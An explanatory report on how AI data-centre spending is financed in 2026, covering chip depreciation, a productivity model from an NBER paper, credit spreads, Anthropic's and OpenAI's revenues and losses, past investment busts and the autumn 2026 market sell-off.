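The table runs from the fastest source to dry up to the slowest. The times are rough judgements.

| Source of money | What could stop it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New borrowing by neoclouds | A bad spell in the markets | Days to weeks |
| Private credit for data-centre vehicles | Doubts about the tenant or the value of the chips | Weeks to months |
| Investment by suppliers | A fall in the supplier's profits or share price | One or more quarters |
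| Hyperscaler bonds | Doubts about the largest companies' ability to repay | Months, and probably only in part |
| Hyperscaler cash flow | A fall in income from advertising, retail and cloud services | A year or more |

Events in 2026 fit this order fairly well. In July Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds despite a cool reception, while demand was weak for $12.3 billion of bonds tied to a Meta data centre in Texas. After the autumn sell-off, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some borrowers shelved bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Yet borrowers worldwide issued $80 billion of AI-related debt in November, more than in any other month of the year except June, according to *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. It also reports that borrowers with good credit ratings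 issued most of the year's total.

The funding that could disappear fastest is a small part of the total. xAI and four neoclouds together spent about $38 billion on capex in 2025, a tenth of what the five hyperscalers spent. A neocloud that can't borrow stops expanding, but it may not get into serious trouble until its old loans come due. Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans maturing between 2027 and 2029.

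### How long does a chip last?

How long a company expects to use a chip affects its reported profits a good deal. The company spreads the chip's price over those years instead of subtracting it all from its profit in the year of purchase. Each year's share is called depreciation.

Suppose a cloud company pays $100 billion for chips. Renting them out brings in $22 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before interest and tax.

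| | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after running costs | $22.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Yearly depreciation | $25.0 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Yearly profit | −$3.0 billion | +$5.3 billion |

Assuming that the chips last six years instead of four adds $8.3 billion to annual profit without bringing in any more cash. If customers pay to use the chips for six years, the company takes in $132 billion and the purchase was sensible. If they stop paying after four, it takes in only $88 billion. The company will then have reported four years of profits on a losing investment, and must write off the $33 billion of chips still on its books.

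The effect is larger for a company that keeps buying. If it buys another $100 billion of chips each year, the six-year assumption adds $33 billion to profit in the fourth year. The difference then shrinks, and disappears in the sixth year, when depreciation is $100 billion under both methods. So assuming a long life for chips raises reported profit most while a company is expanding fast, as the hyperscalers are now.

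Whether the chips make money also depends on the interest rate. Even with six years of income, the investment in this example returns only about 8.6% a year. In August, hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 yielded an average of 5.7%, according to Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026), and a company borrowing at that rate would make money on these chips. Riskier data-centre companies have had to pay more than 9%, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). A company that borrowed the full price of the chips at that rate would lose money on them.

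### What would have to be true for the spending to pay off?

In National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper 35290, Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the scale of AI investment to how much managers must expect AI to raise productivity for the spending to make sense.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

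Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

The authors set α to one third. In any year there is some chance of a boom, which multiplies productivity in the AI sector by a factor m. Companies invest until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its depreciation, δ, and the return that investors require, r. Leaving aside the chance of further booms, that means

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The paper sets r at 15%. It sets δ at 25% because it assumes servers and chips last four years. Nothing on the right-hand side of the equation changes in a boom, so z/K stays constant. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, companies should own 2.7 times as much capital. An outsider can therefore infer m from what companies spend.

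Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that only replaced worn-out capital, and a quarter wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. The model then has them raise this stock to 620 × m in the first year and maintain it for three more. From 2024 to 2027 that would cost, in billions of dollars:

620 × (m − 1) + 155 + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion that the companies have spent or may spend over those years gives m ≈ 2.7. The 2027 estimate is uncertain, but if spending stayed at $755 billion that year, m would still be about 2.4.

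The paper introduces the problem by stating that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow enough. But its model contains no debt and assumes that companies can always raise money, so it can't give a probability of bankruptcy. The paper says that if managers had overestimated the boom, the result would be loss-making investments, falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcy.

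The equations give a rough estimate of how far returns would fall. If productivity only doubled, companies would own about a third too much capital, and the last dollar invested would return about 8% a year instead of 15%. If productivity rose by only 30%, that dollar would return nothing. Either outcome would disappoint shareholders, but a company that had paid in cash could survive it, while one that had borrowed heavily might not.

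Applied to each company separately, the method shows that Oracle is betting most on higher productivity. Its spending requires productivity to rise by a factor of 6.1, partly because it started with so little AI capital. Microsoft's spending requires a factor of 3.6, Alphabet's 3.1, Meta's 2.5 and Amazon's 2.

The method can't show whether managers are right, because it assumes that they invest sensibly on average. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and give a good reason to doubt the assumption. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may build as though it will win, and together they may build too much.

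Their scenarios also show why a fall in investment would not by itself prove that the earlier spending was a bubble. They assume a 50% chance of a further boom in 2029 and again in 2030, which leaves a 25% chance of neither. In that case, annual investment settles at $441 billion after 2030, about 60% below the 2027 estimate, because companies already own all the capital they want and only replace what wears out. The 25% comes from an assumption of maximum uncertainty, so it isn't a forecast.

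### Would lower share prices lead to cancelled orders?

In a familiar account of an AI crash, share prices fall, nervous lenders charge more, and companies cancel orders because they can no longer afford to borrow. In 2026 there has been more evidence for the first two steps than for the cancellations.

Credit has become more expensive. Lenders measure a borrower's risk by its credit spread, the extra interest it pays compared with a government, usually in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Investors can also insure against a default by buying credit default swaps. Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost 43 basis points a year in August 2025, 213 in August 2026 and a record 325 in October 2026. Világgazdaság reported that Oracle's spread had risen by 178 basis points over three months and CoreWeave's by 557. The rise in swap prices is consistent with a wider spread for Oracle,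 but the newspaper names no source for CoreWeave's much larger rise.

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the usual assumption, a swap premium of 3.25% a year implies a default risk of about 5.4% a year, or 24% over five years. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk* gave five-year figures in October of above 20% for Oracle, about 16% for SpaceX and more than 7% for Nvidia. The real chances are probably lower, because swap sellers charge extra for bearing the risk.

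It is less clear that falling shares caused this, because credit was weakening long before the main fall in share prices. In February investors ordered nearly five times as many hyperscaler bonds as were on sale, but by July they ordered less than twice as many. The S&P 500 index of large US companies did not peak until 6 October, according to the newsletter writer Jared. Shares and credit do move together. In July, Alphabet's shares fell after it raised its forecast for capital spending, and spreads on technology bonds widened. But it is more likely that doubts about the returns on AI hurt both shares and bonds, and that the large supply of new bonds hurt credit further.

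The average yield on hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 was 0.95 percentage points higher in August 2026 than a year earlier. A wider spread over government bonds accounted for 0.61 points of the rise, and higher government bond yields for the other 0.34.

Higher borrowing costs have not yet made the hyperscalers borrow less. For a decade, companies with good credit ratings sold fewer bonds when yields rose, but in 2026 bond sales and yields climbed together, as Vossos reported. One reason is that the extra interest is small compared with the cash flow of the five hyperscalers. Goldman expects them to issue $400 billion of bonds in 2027. An extra percentage point of interest on all of that debt would cost them $4 billion a year, about half a percent of their operating cash flow. For a neocloud that has borrowed most of the money for its chips, an extra point could make a project unprofitable.

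There is even less evidence for the last step. Some borrowers have shelved bond sales, but that doesn't mean they have cancelled chip orders. Alphabet raised its capex forecast in the same month that investors were becoming choosier about hyperscaler bonds. In October a banker at Barclays still expected hyperscaler capex of around $1 trillion in 2027. Existing contracts would also delay any cut.

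Orders could fall more directly if Nvidia or Broadcom could no longer afford to finance its customers. Some of those customers would have to buy less, even if hyperscalers could still borrow cheaply. The supplier's sales would then fall, leaving it even less able to finance customers. Nobody has yet observed this loop in a serious downturn.

### Can cash-rich companies ignore the market?

The five hyperscalers could largely pay for their data centres without borrowing. If nobody would lend to them in 2027 and their operating cash flow stayed at Goldman's figure of $778 billion, they could still spend slightly more than in 2026 by giving up dividends and buybacks. That would be about 29% less than Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend in 2027. Progress would slow, but better chips would still let them buy more computing power each year with the same budget.

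Oracle is much less able to fund its expansion from cash flow. Its forecast capex tripled to $65 billion in 2026, and in February it set up a $50 billion financing programme to pay for the next year's expansion. The other companies' cash flow isn't wholly safe either, because part of it comes from AI developers that themselves depend on investors. Payments on the trillion dollars of leases that have yet to begin will also take a growing share of that cash flow.

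Companies that can afford to keep spending may also choose not to. Alphabet's July forecast made its shares fall even though the company had plenty of cash. If this happens repeatedly, a board may decide to spend less, even if its lenders are still willing to lend.

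## Is there enough paying demand for AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter. Anthropic came close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent more than $2 for every $1 of revenue. Demand is probably strong enough for Anthropic to pay its suppliers over the coming year. From late 2027 its bills get much larger, and it can pay them only if revenue keeps rising for several more years.

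### What do the two companies earn and lose?

The table shows the second and third quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come from its listing documents, which The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) summarise. OpenAI's third-quarter figures come from documents prepared for its investors, which Jin cites in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

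| | Anthropic Q2 | Anthropic Q3 | OpenAI Q2 | OpenAI Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out stock-based pay and, in the third quarter, about $2 billion of charitable donations. With those costs included, the company made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. OpenAI may adjust its figures differently, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible difference in method would close a gap this wide.

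Almost all of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year is an accounting charge. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for Anthropic shares, so the value of what the company owed them rose with its valuation. The charge used no cash. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, although NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) attributes part of the first-half inflow to the timing of payments.

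OpenAI is using up cash quickly. Világgazdaság cites a report in The Information that OpenAI could burn as much as $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. It had aimed to keep its 2025 burn to $8.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Half-Year Revenue Jumps 16% to $4.3 Billion* (2025). Growth has improved OpenAI's margin without reducing its losses. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, but its costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Over those two quarters it lost about as much as in all of 2025, when its operating loss was $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts described in capefearadvisors's *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

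### Was OpenAI's revenue $50 billion or $70 billion?

In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. In November, OpenAI told investors that it had earned $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of only $40 billion a year.

Ordinary growth explains part of the gap, because the run rate reflects September alone, while the quarterly total includes two earlier and smaller months. OpenAI later put its September run rate at almost $50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). That implies revenue of about $4.1 billion in September and $5.9 billion in July and August combined, which is steep but believable growth.

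The other $20 billion came from comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners such as Amazon in its revenue, and OpenAI leaves them out, so investors scaled up OpenAI's revenue to match, as Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains, and arrived at $40 billion for August. When OpenAI said that revenue had grown by 70%, they added 70% to the $40 billion and got roughly $70 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The 70% may instead have described growth since June. A rise from about $29 billion to $50 billion over the summer would roughly fit OpenAI's totals for both quarters.

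The $70 billion figure can't be right under OpenAI's own accounting, because September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August, less than OpenAI earned in an average two months of the spring. This doesn't affect the $10.9 billion loss, because counting partners' sales differently would change reported revenue without giving OpenAI more money.

The difference in accounting also makes it unclear which company has more revenue. Cloud partners brought in half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If they still do, removing those sales would leave Anthropic with about $8.5 billion for the third quarter, less than OpenAI's revenue.

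### How much of Anthropic's computing earns money?

News reports often divide Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 into 27% for serving customers and 73% for training, research and free use. Anthropic's figures broadly support this split. The company reported $2.38 billion as the cost of serving customers, which is 26.6% of its spending on compute and infrastructure. But Tom's Hardware treated that whole cost as computing, so 27% is an upper limit.

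Free users account for little of the remainder, at most $640 million, or 7% of the total. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 66%. A year earlier, serving customers took at most 44%. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving, so serving was about 40% of the two combined.

The low share is mostly good news for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents, so paid use of Claude overall makes money before research costs.

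Treating the 73% as optional would be a mistake, though. Sacra notes that many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever is better at the time. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and thezvi attributes this partly to a run of Claude models that users liked less than OpenAI's. If he is right, AI companies have to spend on research to keep their customers.

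The serving share has probably risen since June, because the $5 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic added in the third quarter was probably meant to serve customers. Anthropic's total compute spending rose by about 78% from the second quarter to the third, much faster than its revenue.

### When is fast growth too slow?

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, while most of its own compute contracts bind it for years. At the end of September, its customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic owed over the next twelve months.

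Until the summer, Anthropic's revenue kept up with its contracts. Its minimum purchase commitments rose nearly fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June, while its quarterly revenue rose more than fivefold. By late October it had signed about $245 billion more, some of it in leases. That nearly doubled the total in four months, while revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter.

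The filing of 2 November allows a rough estimate of how much Anthropic needs to grow. Anthropic expected to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. That leaves $378 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, compute took 58% of revenue and Anthropic came close to breaking even. To keep compute at that share, revenue would have to average $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace.

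Anthropic would reach that average if its revenue grew by about 10% a quarter, or almost 50% a year, until the end of 2030. Its revenue has recently grown far faster, but few companies have kept up that rate from a base this large. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic signs no more contracts, though it will certainly want to.

Suppose instead that revenue doubles to about $136 billion a year and then levels off. After paying for compute, Anthropic would have about $20 billion a year left for its other costs, which were running at about $31 billion a year in the third quarter, including donations. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it launched a share sale to raise up to $64 billion more, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. It could therefore cover the shortfall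 for years, but it would struggle to order the chips for much larger models.

### What must one data centre earn?

The same problem appears in a single AI data centre. The figures below are round assumptions for a large one that costs $40 billion. Its owner wants to recover the money plus a return of 8% a year.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $30 billion, in use for 5 years | $7.5 billion |
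| Building and power equipment | $10 billion, in use for 20 years | $1.0 billion |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | | $1.5 billion |
| Total | | $10.0 billion |

The owner breaks even if it rents out the whole site for $10 billion a year. If tenants want only 70% of the capacity, it must charge them 43% more per chip to break even, which it can hardly do in a weak market. Switching the machines off would save only $1.5 billion of the $10 billion, so when demand is weak the owner will rent them out at almost any price that covers the electricity.

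Assuming steady rents is also optimistic, because newer chips make old ones less valuable. If the rent fell by 20% each year, the site would have to bring in about $14.4 billion in its first year to repay the same investment over five years. Most of the profit therefore has to come early, and a data centre that opens a year before its customers arrive may never earn back its investment.

Suppose an AI developer rents the site for $10 billion and uses it as Anthropic used its compute in the first half of 2026. Of that rent, $2.7 billion pays for the compute that serves customers. Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent this way, and at that rate the developer would take in about $18.5 billion. Partner fees and marketing would take 19% of this, leaving $15 billion for the rent, staff and all other costs. If competition cut the developer's prices by a third and customers used no more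 than before, the revenue left after partner fees and marketing would cover only the rent.

### Can customers use more while revenue stalls?

Price cuts of that size are already happening. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, Jin reported. In October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic estimated its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices.

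After a 40% price cut, customers must buy 67% more for revenue to stay level. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thought Anthropic could offset falling prices if use of Claude grew faster than prices fell.

The effect of a price cut depends on whether costs fall too. Anthropic said it preserved its margins when it launched Opus 5.5, which made a task about 40% cheaper for customers. If the new model also needs 40% fewer chips per task, the company would earn as much as before from each busy chip, but would have work for only 60% of its chips until customers brought more. Because it has already agreed to pay for all of them, more efficient software can leave some idle even while use is rising. In 2026, though, Anthropic was short of chips.

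Some price cuts don't reflect lower costs. PitchBook (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers. It says Meta can afford this because it makes its money from advertising and doesn't need to profit from selling AI. Chinese developers also push prices down by releasing models that anyone can download and adapt. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi, as Sacra notes, and so needs Claude less. A price war like this would help the companies that buy AI and hurt whoever had paid for the data centres.

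### Are the buyers gaining anything?

Brookings listed adoption among its warning signs because slow uptake would show that investors had been too optimistic. The number of buyers has grown fast. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even though some of them had left.

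Consumers are slower to pay. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, and that share rose only slightly in the third quarter. OpenAI has begun to show advertisements and hopes they will improve its margins.

None of these figures show that AI has made the buyers more profitable. AI spending is a cost to them, and usage-based charges rise with the amount of work the model does, whether or not that work is valuable. If a software company's programmers produce twice as much code with Claude, Anthropic gets paid for that use even if the company ships no more products. Evidence of a gain would be more finished output, lower costs or higher profits.

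Evidence of that kind is much thinner than the revenue figures. The accounting firm PwC, for instance, reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC sells services based on Claude, and a faster process raises profit only if the client then spends less or sells more.

Still, the ninefold rise in spending is probably not just experimentation, because companies don't usually increase a budget that much for something useless. They may well be spending because they expect gains that the evidence doesn't yet show. If the gains disappoint, customers who pay by use can cut back within a month, and Anthropic's revenue would fall long before its contracts expired.

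### How strong is the sceptics' case?

In October 2025 the writer Ed Zitron reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in nine months, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. According to OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025), he argued that the gap would widen as the company grew. The listing documents later showed that his revenue estimate was almost exactly right, but that Anthropic's position was worse than he thought, because it had spent $4.4 billion on compute from all suppliers, or 172% of revenue. His prediction was wrong, however, as compute fell to 57% of revenue in the same nine months of 2026, when Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and earned $33.2 billion.

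That reversal is the best reply to the claim that AI companies lose more money the more they sell. It applies much better to Anthropic than to OpenAI, whose losses grew from the second quarter to the third even though its revenue grew by a larger percentage than its costs.

Sceptics have a more durable argument about future growth. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections, as quoted by thezvi. Business Today reported that the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, about a tenth of the valuation investors were considering.

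Anthropic's revenue has weak points too. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. The top five supplied 21% in the third quarter, which suggests that the concentration is easing. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it would lose that money by enforcing them.

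thezvi calls the projections modest in many ways and would bet on them at good enough odds. He also quotes a forecaster who had bet that Anthropic's run rate would not grow tenfold during 2026, which would take it to about $90 billion. The forecaster had written the bet off as lost, but after the slower third quarter he gave himself a 30% chance of winning. Sacra estimated the run rate at $80 billion by the end of October. Either outcome would leave Anthropic growing far faster than 10% a quarter, so missing the most ambitious forecasts wouldn't by itself produce a shortfall. Marcus could be right about the projections and Anthropic could still pay for its chips.

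## How likely is a collapse in AI investment, and did one begin in late 2026?

Chip and neocloud shares crashed in the autumn of 2026, but the companies that do most of the spending had announced no major cuts by early December. A contraction could still follow. In one earlier bust, investment peaked two years after share prices did, so a decline that starts with this sell-off might not show up in spending figures until 2027 or 2028.

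### How often do booms end in a crash?

The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tried to measure this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), named after Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. To test his view, they sorted US shares from 1926 to 2014 into industries and looked for run-ups, in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They excluded industries that were only recovering from an earlier fall. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the following two years.

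"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. Bigger rises were more likely to end in one. An industry that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about one time in five, and one that had beaten it by 150 points crashed about four times in five. Fama was still partly right, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising, and average returns after a run-up were not unusually low. The industries that did crash first rose roughly another 30% over about six months.

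Crashes were more likely when prices were volatile, when their rise was accelerating and when companies were issuing many new shares. The last of these conditions was present in 2026. SpaceX and Anthropic held the two largest stock-market listings on record within six months of each other.

The study is a rough guide to AI at best. Several of its 40 run-ups came from the same few booms, so they are not independent. AI investment also spans several industries, including chipmakers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and firms with no listed shares. Above all, the study measures share prices, not investment. Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026), a column by James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal, notes that chip shares roughly doubled and then fell 43%. If that rise met the study's two-year test, chip shares have already had their crash, yet spending on chips kept growing.

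Falls across the whole market are also a poor predictor of wider damage. Jared counted 45 falls of at least 10% in US shares since 1929. Fifteen coincided with a recession and 29 did not. The remaining one, presumably the current fall, is undecided.

### What happened to investment in earlier busts?

Three earlier busts show how prices, spending and technology can part company. The figures for prices and investment are approximate.

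| Bust | Prices | Investment | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Peaked in 1845, down about two-thirds by 1850 | Peaked in 1847, down by more than half by 1850 | Nearly all the lines stayed in use |
| US telecoms, from 2000 | Surviving cable companies lost 90% or more | Down by about half within three years | Internet traffic kept growing |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | No good index | Government and business both cut AI budgets | This branch of AI stalled, while others continued with less money |

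Railway investment fell later than share prices because many investors had bought shares in instalments. They still owed the remaining payments after prices fell, and the companies used that money to finish their lines. AI developers and hyperscalers have made similar commitments to pay later. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Telecoms companies relied more on new borrowing, so their spending fell sooner. Neoclouds are more like the telecoms companies.

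The telecoms boom also rested on a factual error, according to Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias and is quoted in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* Companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. The technology worked and demand was growing fast, but the industry still went bust because it had built for much faster growth. Anthropic would face the same problem if its revenue doubled and then levelled off.

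The AI winter (a period when funding for AI research dried up) had a different cause. Companies in the 1980s bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed outside narrow tasks, while ordinary computers became good enough to replace the special machines built to run them. Funding fell after the technology disappointed its buyers. No comparable disappointment had occurred by November 2026, when the best models were still improving at a steady rate.

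After a bust, old AI data centres would be less useful than old railways were. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *When it all comes crashing down* cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who points out that AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years, whereas cheap fibre served newcomers for decades. A developer that survived a bust could buy computing power cheaply for a while, but would soon need funding for new chips.

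All three cases are on the list because they ended badly, so they can't show how often a fall in prices leads to a fall in investment. In a recent counterexample, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap and capable model made investors wonder whether AI would need so many chips. The loss of roughly $590 billion was then the largest by any company in one day. The five biggest spenders nevertheless raised their capex by more than two-thirds that year.

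That shock was easier to ignore than the one in 2026. It changed investors' opinion of how many chips AI would need, but chip buyers still had plenty of cash and soon decided that cheaper AI was a reason to build more. They now depend more on outside money, so a similar fall could do more harm.

### What happened in autumn 2026?

The S&P 500 and Nvidia both reached records on 6 October, but Chinese AI shares were already falling. By late October, the technology-heavy STAR 50 index was about 40% below its midyear peak, according to Reuters figures reported in Sterling's *Bubble or Boom?* (2026). In the United States, investors worried first about CoreWeave, which had borrowed heavily and faced rising interest rates. *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company's shares lost more than 40% in the month to 10 November and that its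 debt was $46.9 billion.

At the end of October, the doubts spread to the largest companies. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in one day after announcing their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13% in one trading day. Its quarterly free cash flow had dropped to minus $9.1 billion, from $24.5 billion a year earlier.

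Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Two days later the S&P 500 fell 4.36%, the Nasdaq fell 5.52% and Nvidia fell more than 9%, according to IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom*. Taiwan's market, which is full of chipmakers, also fell by a record number of points, and The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) linked that fall to uncertainty over US policy on data centres.

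The next shock was Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, which had little to do with demand for AI. He resigned over a personal relationship that had raised national-security concerns, and has since said he does not believe he disclosed sensitive information. Nvidia's chairman said the following week that the board did not intend to bring him back, and the company's shares lost about 23% in the week to 20 November. The S&P 500 fell 3.7% that day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Rockets 33% After Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and closed in a correction.

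On Monday 23 November the board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press). Nvidia's shares rose by about a third that day, but they had nearly halved beforehand, so they were still about 30% below their record.

CoreWeave's shares rose 24% on the same news. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* explains that investors had feared Nvidia would stop backing the debts of neoclouds. For the shares to move that much, investors must think CoreWeave depends heavily on Nvidia's support.

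The Friday figures in the table come from Outlook Business and Fakti (2026). Those for 1 December come from the Reuters report *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) and from *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* (HeadTopics). The level of the October record is calculated from these figures.

| Date | S&P 500 | Below its record | Nvidia below its record | Anthropic share price |
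|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 7,818 | – | – | not yet listed |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 11.6% | 47.5% | $88.91 |
| 1 December | 7,404 | 5.3% | about 34% | $110.76 |

The S&P 500 had left correction territory by December, but Nvidia was still deep in it. The index barely moved on 2 December, while Nvidia fell again after congressional leaders criticised Huang's testimony, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

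About two-thirds of the S&P 500's fall from its peak to that Friday's close happened on two days, 5 and 20 November. The main trigger was politics on one day and Nvidia's leadership crisis on the other, so the size of the fall exaggerates how much investors had learned about AI's finances. The October falls in CoreWeave and Alphabet shares are better evidence of financial trouble, because investors were reacting to debt and cash flow.

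### What did Anthropic's listing show?

Anthropic went public in the middle of the Nvidia crisis. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, well above the $64 billion reported at its launch. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees. Without those shares, it was about $1.1 trillion.

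Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The buyers included Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million public shares. Anthropic therefore received about $105 billion before fees from the two sales. A quarter of that came from the private sale, and many of the buyers in that sale make chips or sell computing power. This is circular financing again, although the public sale attracted orders for several times the shares on offer.

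The headlines about Anthropic's $2 trillion debut reflect only the opening share price of $111.50 on 19 November (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The next day's 8.5% fall to $88.91 implies a first-day close of about $97. The shares dipped below $83 the following week, then climbed back to almost $111 by 1 December. Anthropic had sold only about 6% of its equity to the public, and prices can swing widely when so few shares are available to trade.

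Anthropic's research depends more on its cash than on its share price. The listing raised its cash and available credit from $147 billion in September to about $250 billion. If revenue covered its other costs, that would pay for roughly two and a half years of the compute it has already committed to buy. Anthropic would therefore be much better protected from a financial crash in 2027 than most of the industry.

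OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic. It planned to list in 2026 but postponed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety as the reason. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, so Anthropic's success is weak evidence of the terms investors would offer OpenAI.

### Has anyone cut spending?

The largest cloud companies mostly kept to their plans in October. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) collects their forecasts for 2026, shown here in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate.

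| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's is the only reduction. The company spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, and it blames outside providers for delivering computing capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期*. That article assigns the $170 billion to later periods, but the figure fits 2026, because Microsoft had spent $118.1 billion by September and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter.

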